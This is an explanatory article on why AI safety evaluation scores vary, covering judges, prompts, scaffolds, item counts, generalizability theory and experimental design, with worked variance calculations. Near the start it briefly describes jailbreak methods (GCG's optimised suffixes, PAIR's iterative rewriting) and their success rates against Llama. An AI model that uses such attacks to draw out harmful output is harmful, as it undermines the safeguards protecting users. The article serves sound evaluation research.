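# Sources of Variance in AI Safety Evaluation Results: Elicitation Methods, Graders and Item Counts

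## What produces a safety evaluation score, and what can make it vary

A safety evaluation measures how often an AI system does something its developers or regulators don't want it to do, such as writing malware on request. Evaluators give the system a set of requests, grade the responses and report a score, usually the percentage they count as unsafe. Developers consult these scores before releasing a model, and researchers use them to compare attacks and defences.

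A safety evaluation score depends on the model, but also on which requests the evaluators chose, how they presented them to the model, and who or what graded the responses. Two teams can therefore test the same model and publish different percentages without either having made a mistake.

### One request, from test item to score

Somebody has to choose each item (a test question or request) in a safety evaluation, such as "write a phishing email to a bank's customers". According to *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025), public safety datasets usually hold only 100 to 500 harmful prompts, and research teams often cut them down further, sometimes to 40 or 50, without documenting how. Some items are also doubtful. For example, AdvBench, a widely used dataset, includes questions about drugs that are illegal only in some jurisdictions.

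Evaluators then choose an elicitation method, which is how they draw out the behaviour. They can ask the model directly, or they can attack it. For example, GCG is an algorithm that appends a string of characters optimised to make a compliant answer more likely, while PAIR uses a second language model to rewrite the request repeatedly.

The request then reaches the system under test, meaning the model and any software around it. Small technical settings in this system can change the score more than a newcomer would expect. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, and varied details that papers often leave out. With Meta's recommended chat template (the markup that separates the user's words from the model's), the attack success rate was 77%. With the default template of a popular software library, it was 85%. Storing the model's weights at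 lower numerical precision gave 71%, and dropping the system message (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) gave 47%.

A language model assigns probabilities to possible next words and normally samples from them, so it can refuse a request on one run and comply with the same request on the next. Many robustness studies avoid this variation by using greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable word. Beyer and colleagues object that deployed chatbots use sampling, and that a model which looks robust under greedy decoding may still produce harmful text in a significant fraction of sampled runs.

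A grader turns the response into a score. The grader may be a person, a fixed rule or another language model, called a judge. Evaluators choose the judge model, the wording of its instructions and the line between safe and unsafe. In the human labelling for *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of safety judges, malicious code that would not run could still count as harmful if the response showed intent to comply. A team interested in real-world damage might well label the same code safe. The choice of judge also has large effects. When Beyer and colleagues applied two common judges to more than five million responses, the success rates differed by up to 25% for particular attacks and up to 24% across models.

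Last, the evaluators average the results across items. Some make one attempt per item and report the share of unsafe responses. Others make many attempts and count the item as a success for the attacker if any attempt works, which gives the judge more chances to make a mistake that changes the result. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, and its mistakes are independent. If all 100 responses to an item are harmless, the chance of at least one false flag is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

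### Mean, variance and standard error

Score each response 1 if the grader finds it unsafe and 0 if not. The mean of these scores is the unsafe rate. The variance measures how far the individual scores spread around the mean: it is the average squared distance from it, and for scores of 0 and 1 it equals s(1 − s), where s is the rate. The standard error is the typical distance between the mean that evaluators observed and the mean they would get from an unlimited supply of similar items. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for a rate on n independent items:

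SE = √( s(1 − s) / n )

With 5% unsafe responses on 100 items, the standard error is √(0.05 × 0.95 / 100) = 0.022, or about 2.2 percentage points (pp). The usual 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors either way, runs from 0.7% to 9.3%. A symmetric interval is less reliable with only five unsafe responses, and the exact binomial method, which Beyer and colleagues use, gives roughly 1.6% to 11.3%. Under both methods, a reported rate of 5% on 100 items is compatible with a true rate several times lower or about twice as high. Halving the standard error takes four times as many items.

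By the same arithmetic, the Llama rates of 77% and 85% would each have a standard error of about 4 pp on 100 items. Chance could easily produce an 8-point gap between two separate samples of that size, but not a fall from 77% to 47%.

The formula assumes, as Miller states, that the questions are a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of questions. He then splits the variance of a score into a part that comes from which questions were drawn and a part that comes from randomness in the model's answer to a given question. If the chance of a positive score is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, the choice of questions accounts for a third of the variance and the sampled answers account for two thirds. Asking each question several times reduces only the variance from the model's answers, while adding more questions reduces both parts.

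### Random error and systematic shift

Averaging reduces random error because the errors differ in direction from one measurement to the next. Collecting more data of the same kind does not reduce a systematic shift, which moves every measurement in the same direction.

Suppose careful human readers would find 5% of a system's responses unsafe, and a strict judge flags all of these but also 4% of the harmless ones. The judge's expected score is then 5% + 0.04 × 95%, or 8.8%. With 100 items, the standard error is 2.8 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval still contains the human figure. With 10,000 items, the standard error drops to 0.3 points and the interval runs from about 8.2% to 9.4%. The extra items make the estimate of this judge's score more precise but don't bring it closer to the human figure, which now lies well outside the interval.

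*A Coin Flip for Safety* compared automated judges with 6,642 human labels on the outputs of attacked models and found that standard judges considerably overestimate attack success. Its annotators labelled only responses that one automated judge had already flagged, so the study is much better evidence about false alarms than about harmful responses that judges miss.

Repeating the grading does not reveal errors that a grader makes consistently. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, gives the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, which is perfectly consistent but wrong. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) reports a pilot in which a judge scored the same 20 responses in two separate runs and gave each response the same score both times. The reliability coefficient was 1.000, the maximum, but a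 bad judge that repeated its scores exactly would also have received 1.000.

When evaluators compare two systems, a shift in scores caused by the judge's strictness leaves the difference between them roughly unchanged only if the judge is equally strict with both. In Beyer and colleagues' data, the gaps between judges vary by model, which suggests that evaluators cannot assume equal strictness.

### Main effects and interactions

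Statisticians call a design choice that can vary a factor, and each of its settings a level. "Judge model" is a factor, and a particular judge model is one of its levels. Suppose evaluators grade the same system with two judges and put the requests in two different prompt wordings, with these unsafe rates (the figures are invented):

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 4% | 6% | 5% |
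| Judge B | 8% | 18% | 13% |
| Average | 6% | 12% | |

A factor's main effect is the change in the score when that factor changes, averaged over the levels of the other factors. Here it is 8 pp for the judge and 6 pp for the prompt. The 6 pp averages two very different effects, since switching prompts adds 2 pp under judge A and 10 pp under judge B. When one factor's effect depends on the level of another like this, it is called an interaction. A team that tried both prompts with judge A alone would miss it and conclude that wording has little effect.

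*Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026), a multilingual study not specific to safety, examines how instructions to a judge change its scores. The identity of the judge accounted for 8.7% of the variance in scores, the prompting strategy for 1.2%, and the interaction between them for 5.6%. The prompting strategy had a considerably larger effect within individual judges than its main effect of 1.2%, because averaging across judges removed much of it. The shares also differed greatly between tasks. The judge's own share was 0.6% in machine translation and 43.8% in summarisation, so a percentage from one evaluation is a poor guide to the next.

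### What the score is supposed to stand for

A judge's strictness is a source of error if the evaluators want to know how judges of its kind would grade a set of responses. If they only want to know how that particular judge grades them, its strictness is part of what they are measuring. The evaluators have to decide which they want to know before they calculate anything.

Formally, this decision is whether to treat a factor as fixed or random. A factor is fixed when only the levels actually used are of interest, and random when those levels stand for a wider set that the evaluators could equally well have used. Brennan illustrates the consequences with a writing test in *An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory*. Mary Smith wants scores that would hold up with other essay prompts and other raters. Sam Jones uses her data but would keep the same prompts every time. The generalizability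 coefficient is the share of variance in averaged scores that reflects stable differences between the people tested. With three prompts and two raters, it is 0.74 for Smith and 0.88 for Jones. Jones's coefficient is higher because he treats the prompts as fixed, so it does not support inferences about scores on different prompts.

For a safety score the options look like this:

| Claim | Fixed | Random | What the error bar has to cover |
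|---|---|---|---|
| This judge's verdict on these items | Items, prompt, judge | Sampled responses | Variation between runs |
| This judge's verdict on comparable items | Prompt, judge | Items, sampled responses | The above, plus the choice of items |
| What comparable judges would say about comparable items, under comparable prompts | None of these | Items, prompts, judges, sampled responses | The above, plus the choice of prompt and judge |

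*New Report*, a February 2026 notice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes between the first two rows. It defines "benchmark accuracy" as performance on a benchmark's own questions and "generalized accuracy" as performance on the wider set of similar questions. The standard formula gives a valid interval for generalized accuracy, but the interval is wider than necessary for benchmark accuracy. Two models may therefore differ significantly on the benchmark's own questions but not on the wider set.

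The bottom row causes the most trouble, because readers tend to interpret a safety score in that sense, while the usual error bar belongs to the row above. The formula uses the spread of scores across items. With one judge and one prompt, a judge that flags more than its peers raises the average, but the spread across items does not show that another judge would have given a different average. Suppose the averages from comparable judges have a standard deviation of 3 pp. For one judge and 100 items, combining this with the 2.2 pp from items gives √(2.2² + 3²), or 3.7 pp. For 10,000 items, the total is still 3.0 pp, though the usual error bar shows 0.2 pp. Adding items narrows the usual interval but does not reduce the error from the choice of judge, so the interval misses the right answer more often.

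In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) compares ordinary standard errors with ones that include prompts, judges and their interactions. The ordinary standard errors were 53 to 70% smaller in a safety application and a political one. (MLCommons, which publishes the safety benchmark in the study, paid Messing's salary for the work.) Reporting practice is often weaker still. Messing lists benchmarks that publish no interval and others whose intervals cover only reruns of the same items. OpenAI notes that its own rerun-based intervals can be too narrow.

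Whether to treat the judge as fixed or random is open to argument. Messing treats items and prompt wordings as random but judge models as fixed, since evaluators usually pick a judge deliberately and do not mean to generalise to other judges. The intervals in the same paper nevertheless allow for new judges, so they are too wide for anyone who cares only about the panel used. They contain the panel's own value 99 to 100% of the time instead of 95%. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) treats three families of prompts as a sample from the broader set of strategies in common use. This is more a convenient assumption than an observed fact, and three hand-picked families are a small sample.

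A study with a single judge cannot show how much scores vary between judges. *An Overview of Generalizability Theory*, a set of teaching slides from the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), calls this "the problem of one": if a study has only one condition of a factor, nobody can estimate that factor's variance from the data, and error figures that leave it out are biased. Using several judges lets researchers measure the spread between them, and averaging their scores reduces its effect. Averaging does not remove a leniency or strictness that all the judges share, which researchers can detect only by comparing the scores with something outside the panel, such as careful human labels.

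### From essay marking to language models

This way of accounting for variance comes from educational testing. In classical test theory, an observed score is a true score plus a single error term. Generalizability theory splits that error among several sources at once, so an examiner can see whether unreliable marks come from the essay topics or from the markers. Cronbach, Gleser, Nanda and Rajaratnam set out the theory in *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements* (1972), which Brennan calls its first comprehensive treatment. Recent work on language models cites both that book and Brennan's *Generalizability Theory* (2001).

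Bayerl and Paul applied the theory to language technology in 2007, well before the current models, to trace disagreement among people who annotate text. It carries over to AI evaluation fairly directly, with the system under test in place of the student, the test item in place of the essay topic, and the judge in place of the marker. Miller's 2024 paper brought the sampling of questions and answers into ordinary evaluation practice, but it had no separate term for the judge. Messing and others (2026) add judges and prompt wordings as separate sources of error. An examining board could afford only so many markers, whereas a second or third language-model judge requires some additional model calls, which evaluators can trade against more items, prompts or repeats within one computing budget.

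## Designing an experiment that separates the factors

To find out how much the judge, the prompt or the scaffold affects a safety score, evaluators have to change these factors deliberately and record the score under each setting. They first state what the score should measure. They then list the factors that vary in practice, choose levels for each, decide which levels to combine, run a small pilot, and fix the analysis before they collect the main data. Early mistakes are hard to fix later, because no statistical method can separate the effects of two factors that always changed together.

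### Target, factors and levels

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, asked whether safety scores measured on a bare model still hold when developers put the same model inside a scaffold, the software that organises its calls. The target was the change in the share of safe responses, relative to one direct call. Gringras tested six models in four configurations:

- Direct: one call containing the test item.
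- ReAct: the model alternates between reasoning and using simple tools (a calculator, a scratchpad and a text search over the prompt).
- Multi-agent: a second copy of the model criticises the first answer, and the first copy may revise it once.
- Map-reduce: the model splits the item into sub-questions, answers each separately, and combines the results in a final call.

The 2,617 items came from four benchmarks. BBQ (800 items) tests for social bias and TruthfulQA (817) for common misconceptions. A combination of XSTest and OR-Bench (500) tests whether a model refuses harmful requests without also refusing harmless ones. The last 500 items test for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever opinion the user expresses.

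Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) provide a useful starting list of factors, although their classification concerns language models that label text for business research. They distinguish five sources of variance: how researchers specify the construct, the interface, the model, the extraction of an answer from the output, and aggregation across the system. In a safety evaluation, these correspond roughly to the definition of harm, the prompt and scaffold, the judge, the software that reads the judge's verdict, and the rule for combining several attempts. A factor belongs in the experiment if it differs between evaluations that readers will treat as interchangeable, or between the evaluation and real use. Evaluators can hold the other factors constant, but their conclusions then apply only to the settings they chose. Gringras set the temperature (the randomness of sampling) to zero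 for every model that allowed it, so the study provides little evidence about how scaffolds behave at higher temperatures.

Each factor needs at least two levels, and the levels should span the range the conclusion covers. Gringras's scaffolds were reasonable default versions, without the tuning or external search of a commercial product. A small effect from the ReAct scaffold is therefore weak evidence about agents that browse the web.

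A level can also combine several changes. Each of Gringras's scaffolds has its own internal prompts, and the critic is instructed to look for unsafe, biased or sycophantic answers. If the multi-agent score changes, the cause could be the second copy of the model or the wording of its instructions. Gringras acknowledges that the main experiment cannot separate these causes. A follow-up experiment separated the effect of the wording from that of the number of calls by comparing three chains that each made four calls and differed only in how forcefully the instructions asked for a review.

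### Prompt variants have to ask for the same thing

Prompt variants need particular care, because a badly chosen one can dominate the results. In Messing's experiment on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, paraphrasing the prompts accounted for only 0.5% of the variance. Messing distinguishes these paraphrases from changes in formatting, which shifted accuracy by up to 76 percentage points in earlier work by Sclar and colleagues (2024).

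A single missing instruction could also have a large effect. A model that hasn't been told to reply with a letter may explain its answer in a sentence, and a scorer that looks for a letter will mark a correct answer wrong. Suppose four prompt variants each score 80% and a fifth scores 30% for this reason. The standard deviation across all five is 20 pp, but it is zero without the fifth. An evaluator who mistook this for sensitivity to wording would add more prompt variants instead of restoring the instruction, which would solve the problem.

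Evaluators can treat prompt wordings as a random factor, and count the spread in their scores as measurement error, only if all the wordings measure the same quantity. A wording that changes the task, the information supplied, the definition of harm or the permitted answers measures a different quantity, and the gap between its score and the others is the effect of that change. An evaluator interested in the change can study it as a fixed factor.

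The judge prompts in Zhang (2026), *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, show where the line might fall. Zhang studied how the wording of a judge's instructions affects scores on HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful behaviours. Six of the 12 prompts are "atomic", meaning they tell the judge to break a response into claims and flag the response if any claim gives actionable dangerous information. The other six are "holistic" and ask for a single overall assessment. Half of each group also give the judge an expert persona, which makes four combinations. Zhang wrote three wordings of each combination, labelled v1, v2 and v3.

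Although all 12 prompts share a definition of harm and an output format, a claim-by-claim check and an overall assessment are arguably different questions, so that contrast is better treated as a fixed factor. The three wordings within a combination are much better candidates for measurement error. They were meant to be equivalent, but the v3 wordings produced higher harmful rates than v1 and v2 in nearly every comparison. They remain suitable because such an experiment should measure unintended differences in strictness.

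Evaluators should therefore check that the variants are equivalent before they look at the scores. Someone who hasn't seen the results can read the variants and confirm that they call for the same answers, and a short trial can show whether one variant produces many more unreadable responses. Dropping a variant later because its score is an outlier would remove real variation along with the mistakes. Variants can also be too similar. Messing used a language model to paraphrase a starting prompt and treated the resulting prompt variance as a lower bound, because prompts written by different researchers may vary more.

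### Which combinations to run

In a fully crossed design, evaluators run every level of each factor with every level of the others. Gringras put all 2,617 items through all 24 pairs of model and configuration, which gives 62,808 records. The table compares this with three cheaper designs that Gringras could have used for the same items and models:

| Design | Records | What it can estimate | What it leaves out |
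|---|---|---|---|
| Fully crossed: every item goes through all 24 pairs | 62,808 | Effects of model and configuration, their interaction, and how each item responds | Nothing among these factors |
| Partial: each item goes through 12 of the 24 pairs, in rotation | 31,404 | The same effects and interaction, less precisely | The full set of results for any one item |
| Nested: each item goes through one configuration, with all six models | 15,702 | The same effects and interaction, with much more noise | Whether an item's result changes with the configuration |
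| One factor at a time: four configurations for one model, and only direct calls for the other five | 23,553 | The effect of configuration on one model, and differences between models called directly | Whether configuration affects the models differently |

One factor is nested in another when each of its levels occurs with only one level of the other. In the nested design above, each configuration has its own items, so a configuration may score lower because its items are harder. If each configuration gets 654 items and the safe rate is 75%, the standard error of the difference between two configurations is about 2.4 pp for one model. Using the same 654 items for both configurations removes much of the noise from item difficulty. If 15% of the verdicts then changed between configurations, which is close to what Gringras observed, the standard error would be about 1.5 pp.

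Some nesting is unavoidable. Each question belongs to one benchmark, so items are nested in benchmarks even in Gringras's design. The grading method also depends on the benchmark. Software extracts the multiple-choice answers on three of them, while a judge grades the responses to XSTest and OR-Bench. A difference in scores between BBQ and XSTest could therefore come from the topic, the definition of a safe answer or the grader. Statisticians call this confounding, which means that two factors change together, so researchers cannot tell from the data which one produced the effect.

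Partial designs can also confound effects on purpose. For example, two judges, two prompts and two temperatures make eight combinations. An evaluator could run just four of them, using judge B for prompt 1 at low temperature and prompt 2 at high temperature, and judge A for prompt 1 at high temperature and prompt 2 at low temperature. Each judge is then used once with each prompt and once with each temperature. But the apparent effect of the judge now includes any interaction between prompt and temperature, because the two judges score different prompt–temperature combinations. Halving the number of runs this way is reasonable if the interaction is probably small, but a poor choice if its size is unknown.

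The cost of crossing also depends on the factor. Judges can grade saved responses, so adding a judge does not require the tested model to answer again. In a safety experiment, Messing crossed 141 saved responses with five judge prompts, three temperatures, three judges and eight repeats. This took 50,760 calls but cost only about $12. A new scaffold requires new responses, and map-reduce needs several calls for each one. Evaluators on a small budget can usually afford to cross the judges fully and save on elicitation.

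### Why changing one factor at a time misses interactions

Changing one factor at a time does not show how the factors interact. In the invented example from the previous section, judge A gave unsafe rates of 4% with prompt 1 and 6% with prompt 2, while judge B gave 8% and 18%. An evaluator who starts from judge A and prompt 1 and changes one factor at a time sees that the new prompt adds 2 pp and the new judge adds 4 pp. Adding both effects to the starting rate predicts 4 + 2 + 4 = 10% when both change, but the actual rate is 18%.

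The interaction is the difference between the prompt's effect under judge B and its effect under judge A:

(18 − 8) − (6 − 4) = 8 pp

This calculation needs all four rates, and the evaluator measured only three. More items would make those three more precise but would not provide the fourth. The result also depends on the starting point. Starting from judge B and prompt 2, the prompt appears to account for 10 pp and the judge for 12 pp, which implies an impossible rate of −4% for judge A with prompt 1.

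The same applies to larger experiments. The one-at-a-time version of Gringras's study would omit 15 of the 24 pairs of model and configuration, so it could not estimate the 15 quantities, (6 − 1) × (4 − 1), that describe the interaction. It would have missed that map-reduce made some models more sycophantic and others less.

Changing one factor at a time is less efficient than a crossed design, even for estimating main effects. With two factors at two levels and N independent responses of equal variance σ², a crossed design estimates each main effect with variance 4σ²/N, because every response contributes to both estimates. If the evaluator instead changes one factor at a time and divides the N responses equally among three settings, each comparison uses only two of those settings and has variance 6σ²/N, so the evaluator needs 50% more responses for the same precision. One-at-a-time changes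 are still useful for finding bugs or quickly checking whether a factor has any effect in the setting a team already uses.

### A comparison that changed the judge and the prompt together

Zhang's main analysis used one judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, for all 12 judge prompts, so it measured the effect of the prompts with the judge held constant. A supplementary analysis added two more judges, but each judge received different prompts. Sonnet received the v1 and v2 atomic prompts, MiniMax M2 the v1 and v2 holistic prompts, and GLM-5 all the v3 prompts.

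GLM-5 produced the highest average harmful rate, 14.2%, against 7.9% for Sonnet and 8.6% for MiniMax M2. GLM-5 used only v3 prompts, and no other judge in the supplement used them, so its higher rate could come from stricter judging, the prompts, or both. Zhang describes the design as partially confounded and says it does not cleanly separate the two effects.

Because Sonnet had already graded with every prompt in the main analysis, its average rates on the same groups of prompts are available for comparison:

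| Prompts | Judge in the supplement | Rate in the supplement | Sonnet's rate on the same prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic, v1 and v2 | Sonnet | 7.9% | 7.8% |
| Holistic, v1 and v2 | MiniMax M2 | 8.6% | 11.6% |
| All v3 | GLM-5 | 14.2% | 17.0% |

On the v3 prompts, GLM-5 flagged fewer responses than Sonnet. With matching prompts, Sonnet was stricter than both GLM-5 and MiniMax M2, although it looks like the most lenient of the three judges in the supplement alone. GLM-5 and MiniMax M2 never used the same prompt, so it is unknown which of them is stricter or whether judge and prompt interact.

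Zhang collected 28,812 judgments for each analysis, or 57,624 in all. Running three judges on all 12 prompts would have taken about 86,400. Zhang could have fixed the design with fewer judgments by spreading the prompts evenly, so that MiniMax M2 and GLM-5 each graded some prompts from every combination and some of every version. This would have taken the same number of judgments as the actual supplement, and Zhang could have compared each judge with Sonnet on a balanced set of prompts.

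### The pilot

Messing recommends a small crossed pilot to find out which factors are worth spending money on. A pilot with 30 items, two prompt wordings and three repeats takes 180 calls, costs less than a dollar and is enough to identify the largest source of variance among the factors tested. Using three wordings and five repeats takes 450 calls and gives a usable estimate of the prompt component. Both versions use one judge, so they cannot measure disagreement between judges, which was the largest source of variance in Messing's safety data. Messing adds a second judge only in the most thorough version, and only on a subset of the items. For a safety benchmark that relies on judges, including two from the start makes more sense, even though this doubles the 450 calls to 900.

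A pilot is also the time to read raw responses next to their scores. Gringras found two bugs this way while testing commercial agent frameworks. A faulty text-matching rule created a false gap of 48 percentage points on a test of factual recall, and a missing formatting step produced a score of 0% on another test.

Reading the items is also worthwhile. The first set that Gringras registered as a sycophancy test turned out to contain factual questions about AI, such as whether the model uses self-attention, a standard component of language models. Gringras kept these as a control unrelated to safety and registered actual sycophancy items in an addendum.

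In Gringras's pilot runs, map-reduce also removed the answer options from the TruthfulQA sub-questions, so the model was answering a different question from the one in the benchmark. In a study of prompt wording, this would be a fault, like a missing answer-format instruction. In Gringras's study, it was part of the effect being measured, because developers who deploy this scaffold would get the same behaviour. However, a lower score need not mean that the model has become less safe.

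### Fixing the analysis in advance

Researchers who choose exclusions, scoring rules and statistical models after seeing the results can reach many different conclusions from the same data. To limit this freedom, they can preregister the study by publishing a dated plan first. Before collecting data, Gringras registered the hypotheses, the statistical model, the scoring and exclusion rules, and a margin of ±2 percentage points within which a scaffold would count as equivalent to a direct call. The plan also listed 29 analytic choices that could affect the outcome, some of which Gringras later varied to see whether the main conclusion held.

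Gringras also blinded the grading. Before the judge saw a response, software removed traces of the scaffold, the model's reasoning and anything that identified the model. This matters only for the 19.3% of records that a judge graded, because such information can't bias the rule that extracts multiple-choice answers. Even with blinding, the primary judge, Gemini 3 Flash, might recognise the style of a related model such as Gemini 3 Pro, one of the six under test.

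Of the 62,808 records, Gringras analysed 60,112. The 2,696 exclusions consist of:

- 2,000 sycophancy records for Gemini 3 Pro, which the provider had answered with an older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro;
- 625 empty responses;
- 66 GPT-5.2 records that contained the prompt for a different item;
- 5 responses that the judge could not score.

The first exclusion left the crossed design incomplete, so simple averages across it are misleading. Gemini's direct score is 89.6% over three benchmarks, while Claude Opus 4.6's is 85.2% over four. The fourth is sycophancy, where every model does badly. On the three benchmarks they share, Opus scores about 94%.

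When the software could not read a multiple-choice answer, Gringras counted it as unsafe. This rule can change the direction of a result. ReAct lowers Gemini's multiple-choice score by 1.6 pp under the rule but raises it by 0.6 pp if unreadable answers are left out. Reporting both figures, as Gringras does, lets readers see how much the result depends on the rule.

Gringras published a table of nine deviations from the plan, including four that later revisions had resolved. For example, an earlier version detected refusals with keywords instead of the registered judge. Gringras then switched to the registered judge and reports that the keyword method would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. The remaining deviations include adding a sixth model, Mistral Large 2, before unblinding, and replacing the planned statistical model with a simpler regression that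 still accounts for repeated use of the same items.

A more serious concern is that a configuration error limited every call to 1,024 tokens (word fragments) of output, although the plan allowed scaffolded calls up to 2,048. On the judged benchmark, 695 of 1,656 logged Gemini responses had a final call of at least 1,000 tokens, compared with 30 of 1,784 for GPT-5.2. The limit therefore probably cut off far more of Gemini's answers, and it may explain some of the differences between these models.

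The follow-up experiment on review instructions also departed from its registration. It was supposed to use new items, but all 600 came from the main dataset, and Gringras did not run the registered tests. The paper presents the results as descriptive.

Gringras also discloses that Claude Opus 4.6, one of the six models tested, was the main model used to build the evaluation software. Many small decisions about prompt formatting and answer extraction could have favoured its typical behaviour, a problem that preregistration could not solve. As safeguards, Gringras used the same prompts and scoring code for every model and released the code.

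Gringras also repeated the analysis without Opus. The estimated loss under map-reduce shrank from 7.3 to 5.6 pp but remained clear, while the small effects of the other two scaffolds were no longer statistically significant. The map-reduce finding therefore does not depend on Opus's scores, but this analysis cannot show whether the software treated Opus fairly. Under map-reduce, the software failed to read 5.7% of Opus's multiple-choice answers, the highest failure rate for any model in any configuration, which counts against simple favouritism in answer extraction. Subtler advantages are harder to rule out, and Gringras asks for an independent team to repeat the study with software built using a different model.

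## Estimating how much each factor contributes

Evaluators can use the scores from a crossed design to estimate how much of the variance comes from each factor. With two factors and a complete table, this takes a few lines of arithmetic. Statistical models fitted by computer extend the same calculation to more factors, missing scores and pass/fail results.

### A crossed table worked by hand

In the invented table below, three judges score the same four responses from 0 (harmless) to 10 (extremely harmful). Each response answers a different item.

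| | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Item 2 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Item 3 | 4 | 5 | 9 | 6 |
| Item 4 | 6 | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| Average | 3 | 5 | 7 | 5 |

If items and judges were the only influences and did not interact, each score would equal its item average plus its judge average minus the overall average of 5. For item 1 and judge A, that gives 2 + 3 − 5 = 0. The actual score is 1, which leaves a remainder of 1. All 12 remainders in this table are −1, 0 or 1.

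The next step is to square the deviations and add them up. The item averages differ from 5 by −3, −1, 1 and 3, and each covers three scores, so the sum of squares for items is 3 × (9 + 1 + 1 + 9) = 60. For judges it is 4 × (4 + 0 + 4) = 32, and for the remainders it is 8. Dividing each sum by its degrees of freedom (the number of deviations that can vary independently) gives its mean square.

| Source | Sum of squares | Degrees of freedom | Mean square | Variance component | Share |
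|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 60 | 3 | 20 | (20 − 1.33) / 3 = 6.22 | 55% |
| Judges | 32 | 2 | 16 | (16 − 1.33) / 4 = 3.67 | 33% |
| Remainder | 8 | 6 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 12% |

The subtraction is necessary because noise alone can make averages differ. The expected mean square for items is the remainder component plus three times the item component, since each item average contains three scores. Subtracting 1.33 and dividing by three therefore isolates the item component. For judges the divisor is four. Stanford AIMS Lab applies the same kind of correction to the estimated abilities of AI models. The variance of the raw estimates exceeds the true variance by the average squared standard error, and the excess shrinks as the benchmark gets longer.

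If each judge grades each response only once, the remaining variance combines random variation between gradings with the interaction between items and judges, which is a judge's unusual harshness or leniency on a particular item. To separate the two, each judge must grade each response at least twice.

### From one score to an average

The shares in the last column describe a single score, from one judge on one item. A published result is an average, and averaging shrinks each component by a different amount. For N items crossed with J judges:

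Variance of the average = item component / N + judge component / J + remainder / (N × J)

The table applies this formula to four designs, using the components estimated above:

| Design | From items | From judges | From remainder | Standard error | Judges' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 item, 1 judge | 6.22 | 3.67 | 1.33 | 3.35 | 33% |
| 4 items, 3 judges | 1.56 | 1.22 | 0.11 | 1.70 | 42% |
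| 4 items, 20 judges | 1.56 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 1.33 | 10% |
| 100 items, 1 judge | 0.06 | 3.67 | 0.01 | 1.93 | 98% |

Items account for 55% of the variance of a single score, the largest share. But when one judge scores 100 items, the judge component makes up 98% of the variance of the average, because averaging over items does not reduce it. The standard error of the average is 1.93 points on the 10-point scale. An evaluator who estimated it only from the spread of that judge's scores across items would report 0.27, which covers the items and the remainder (items alone give 0.25). The 0.27 figure is correct for a claim about this judge only, but it is about seven times too small if the score should hold for comparable judges.

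A ranking of factors therefore holds only for a specific design. In this example, items matter more than judges for a single score but much less for the average over 100 items. Messing's safety data show the same pattern. Run-to-run noise and unexplained variation are large for individual items, but each contributes less than 0.5% of the variance of the mean because Messing averages them over many calls. A published share is hard to use unless the paper reports whether it refers to single scores or to an average, and how many items, judges and prompts went into that average.

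The rule for more factors is to divide each variance component by the number of distinct levels, or combinations of levels, in the average. With N items, V prompt wordings, J judges and R repeats, Messing divides the item–prompt interaction by N × V, the prompt–judge interaction by V × J and the run-to-run noise by N × V × J × R. Repeats reduce only the run-to-run noise, so a team that grades everything ten times with one judge and one prompt does not reduce the judge and prompt components.

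### Choosing a method

The hand calculation works because the table is complete and the scores are numbers on a long scale. Real evaluations often lack one or both of these features, so researchers choose among several methods:

| Method | Data it suits | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis of variance | Complete, balanced tables with few factors | Awkward when scores are missing |
| Linear mixed model | Many factors, incomplete tables, numerical scores | Poor fit for pass/fail scores near 0% or 100% |
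| Logistic mixed model | Pass/fail scores | Effects are on a scale that few readers know |
| Bayesian hierarchical model | Small or uneven groups of items, systems or graders | With few levels, results depend on prior assumptions |

### Analysis of variance and eta squared

The hand calculation above is an analysis of variance (ANOVA). Researchers often summarise an ANOVA with eta squared, which is a factor's sum of squares divided by the total. The total here is 100, so eta squared is 60% for items and 32% for judges, with 8% left over. The corresponding shares from the variance components are 55%, 33% and 12%.

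These figures differ because eta squared describes the 12 scores in the table, while variance components estimate how scores would vary across all the items and judges that the evaluators could have used. Eta squared also makes no correction for noise. If the judges in this example were equally strict, noise alone would still give them an expected sum of squares of 2 × 1.33 = 2.67, or about 4% of the new total. This inflation grows when a factor has more levels or the table has fewer scores.

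Partial eta squared leaves the other factors out of the denominator. It divides a factor's sum of squares by that sum plus the remainder:

- Items: 60 / (60 + 8) = 88%
- Judges: 32 / (32 + 8) = 80%

These two figures add up to 168%, so they cannot be shares of one total. A reader who concludes from "partial eta squared = 0.80" that judges explain 80% of the variance overestimates their share by a factor of 2.5. Partial eta squared is more useful for measuring how clearly one factor stands out from the noise once the others are held constant.

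Both measures suit fixed factors, such as the choice between claim-by-claim and overall judging instructions in Zhang's experiment. Variance components measure the contribution of random factors more directly, and only they can be used in the formula for the variance of an average.

### Mixed models

A mixed model contains fixed effects, which are average differences between specific levels, and random effects, for which it estimates a variance. Researchers usually fit it by restricted maximum likelihood (REML), which removes a bias in ordinary maximum likelihood. Ordinary maximum likelihood finds the variances that make the observed scores most probable, but it does not account for the averages also being estimates. With a simple sample of three numbers, it divides the sum of squared deviations by three where the unbiased formula divides by two, so it underestimates the variance by a third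 on average.

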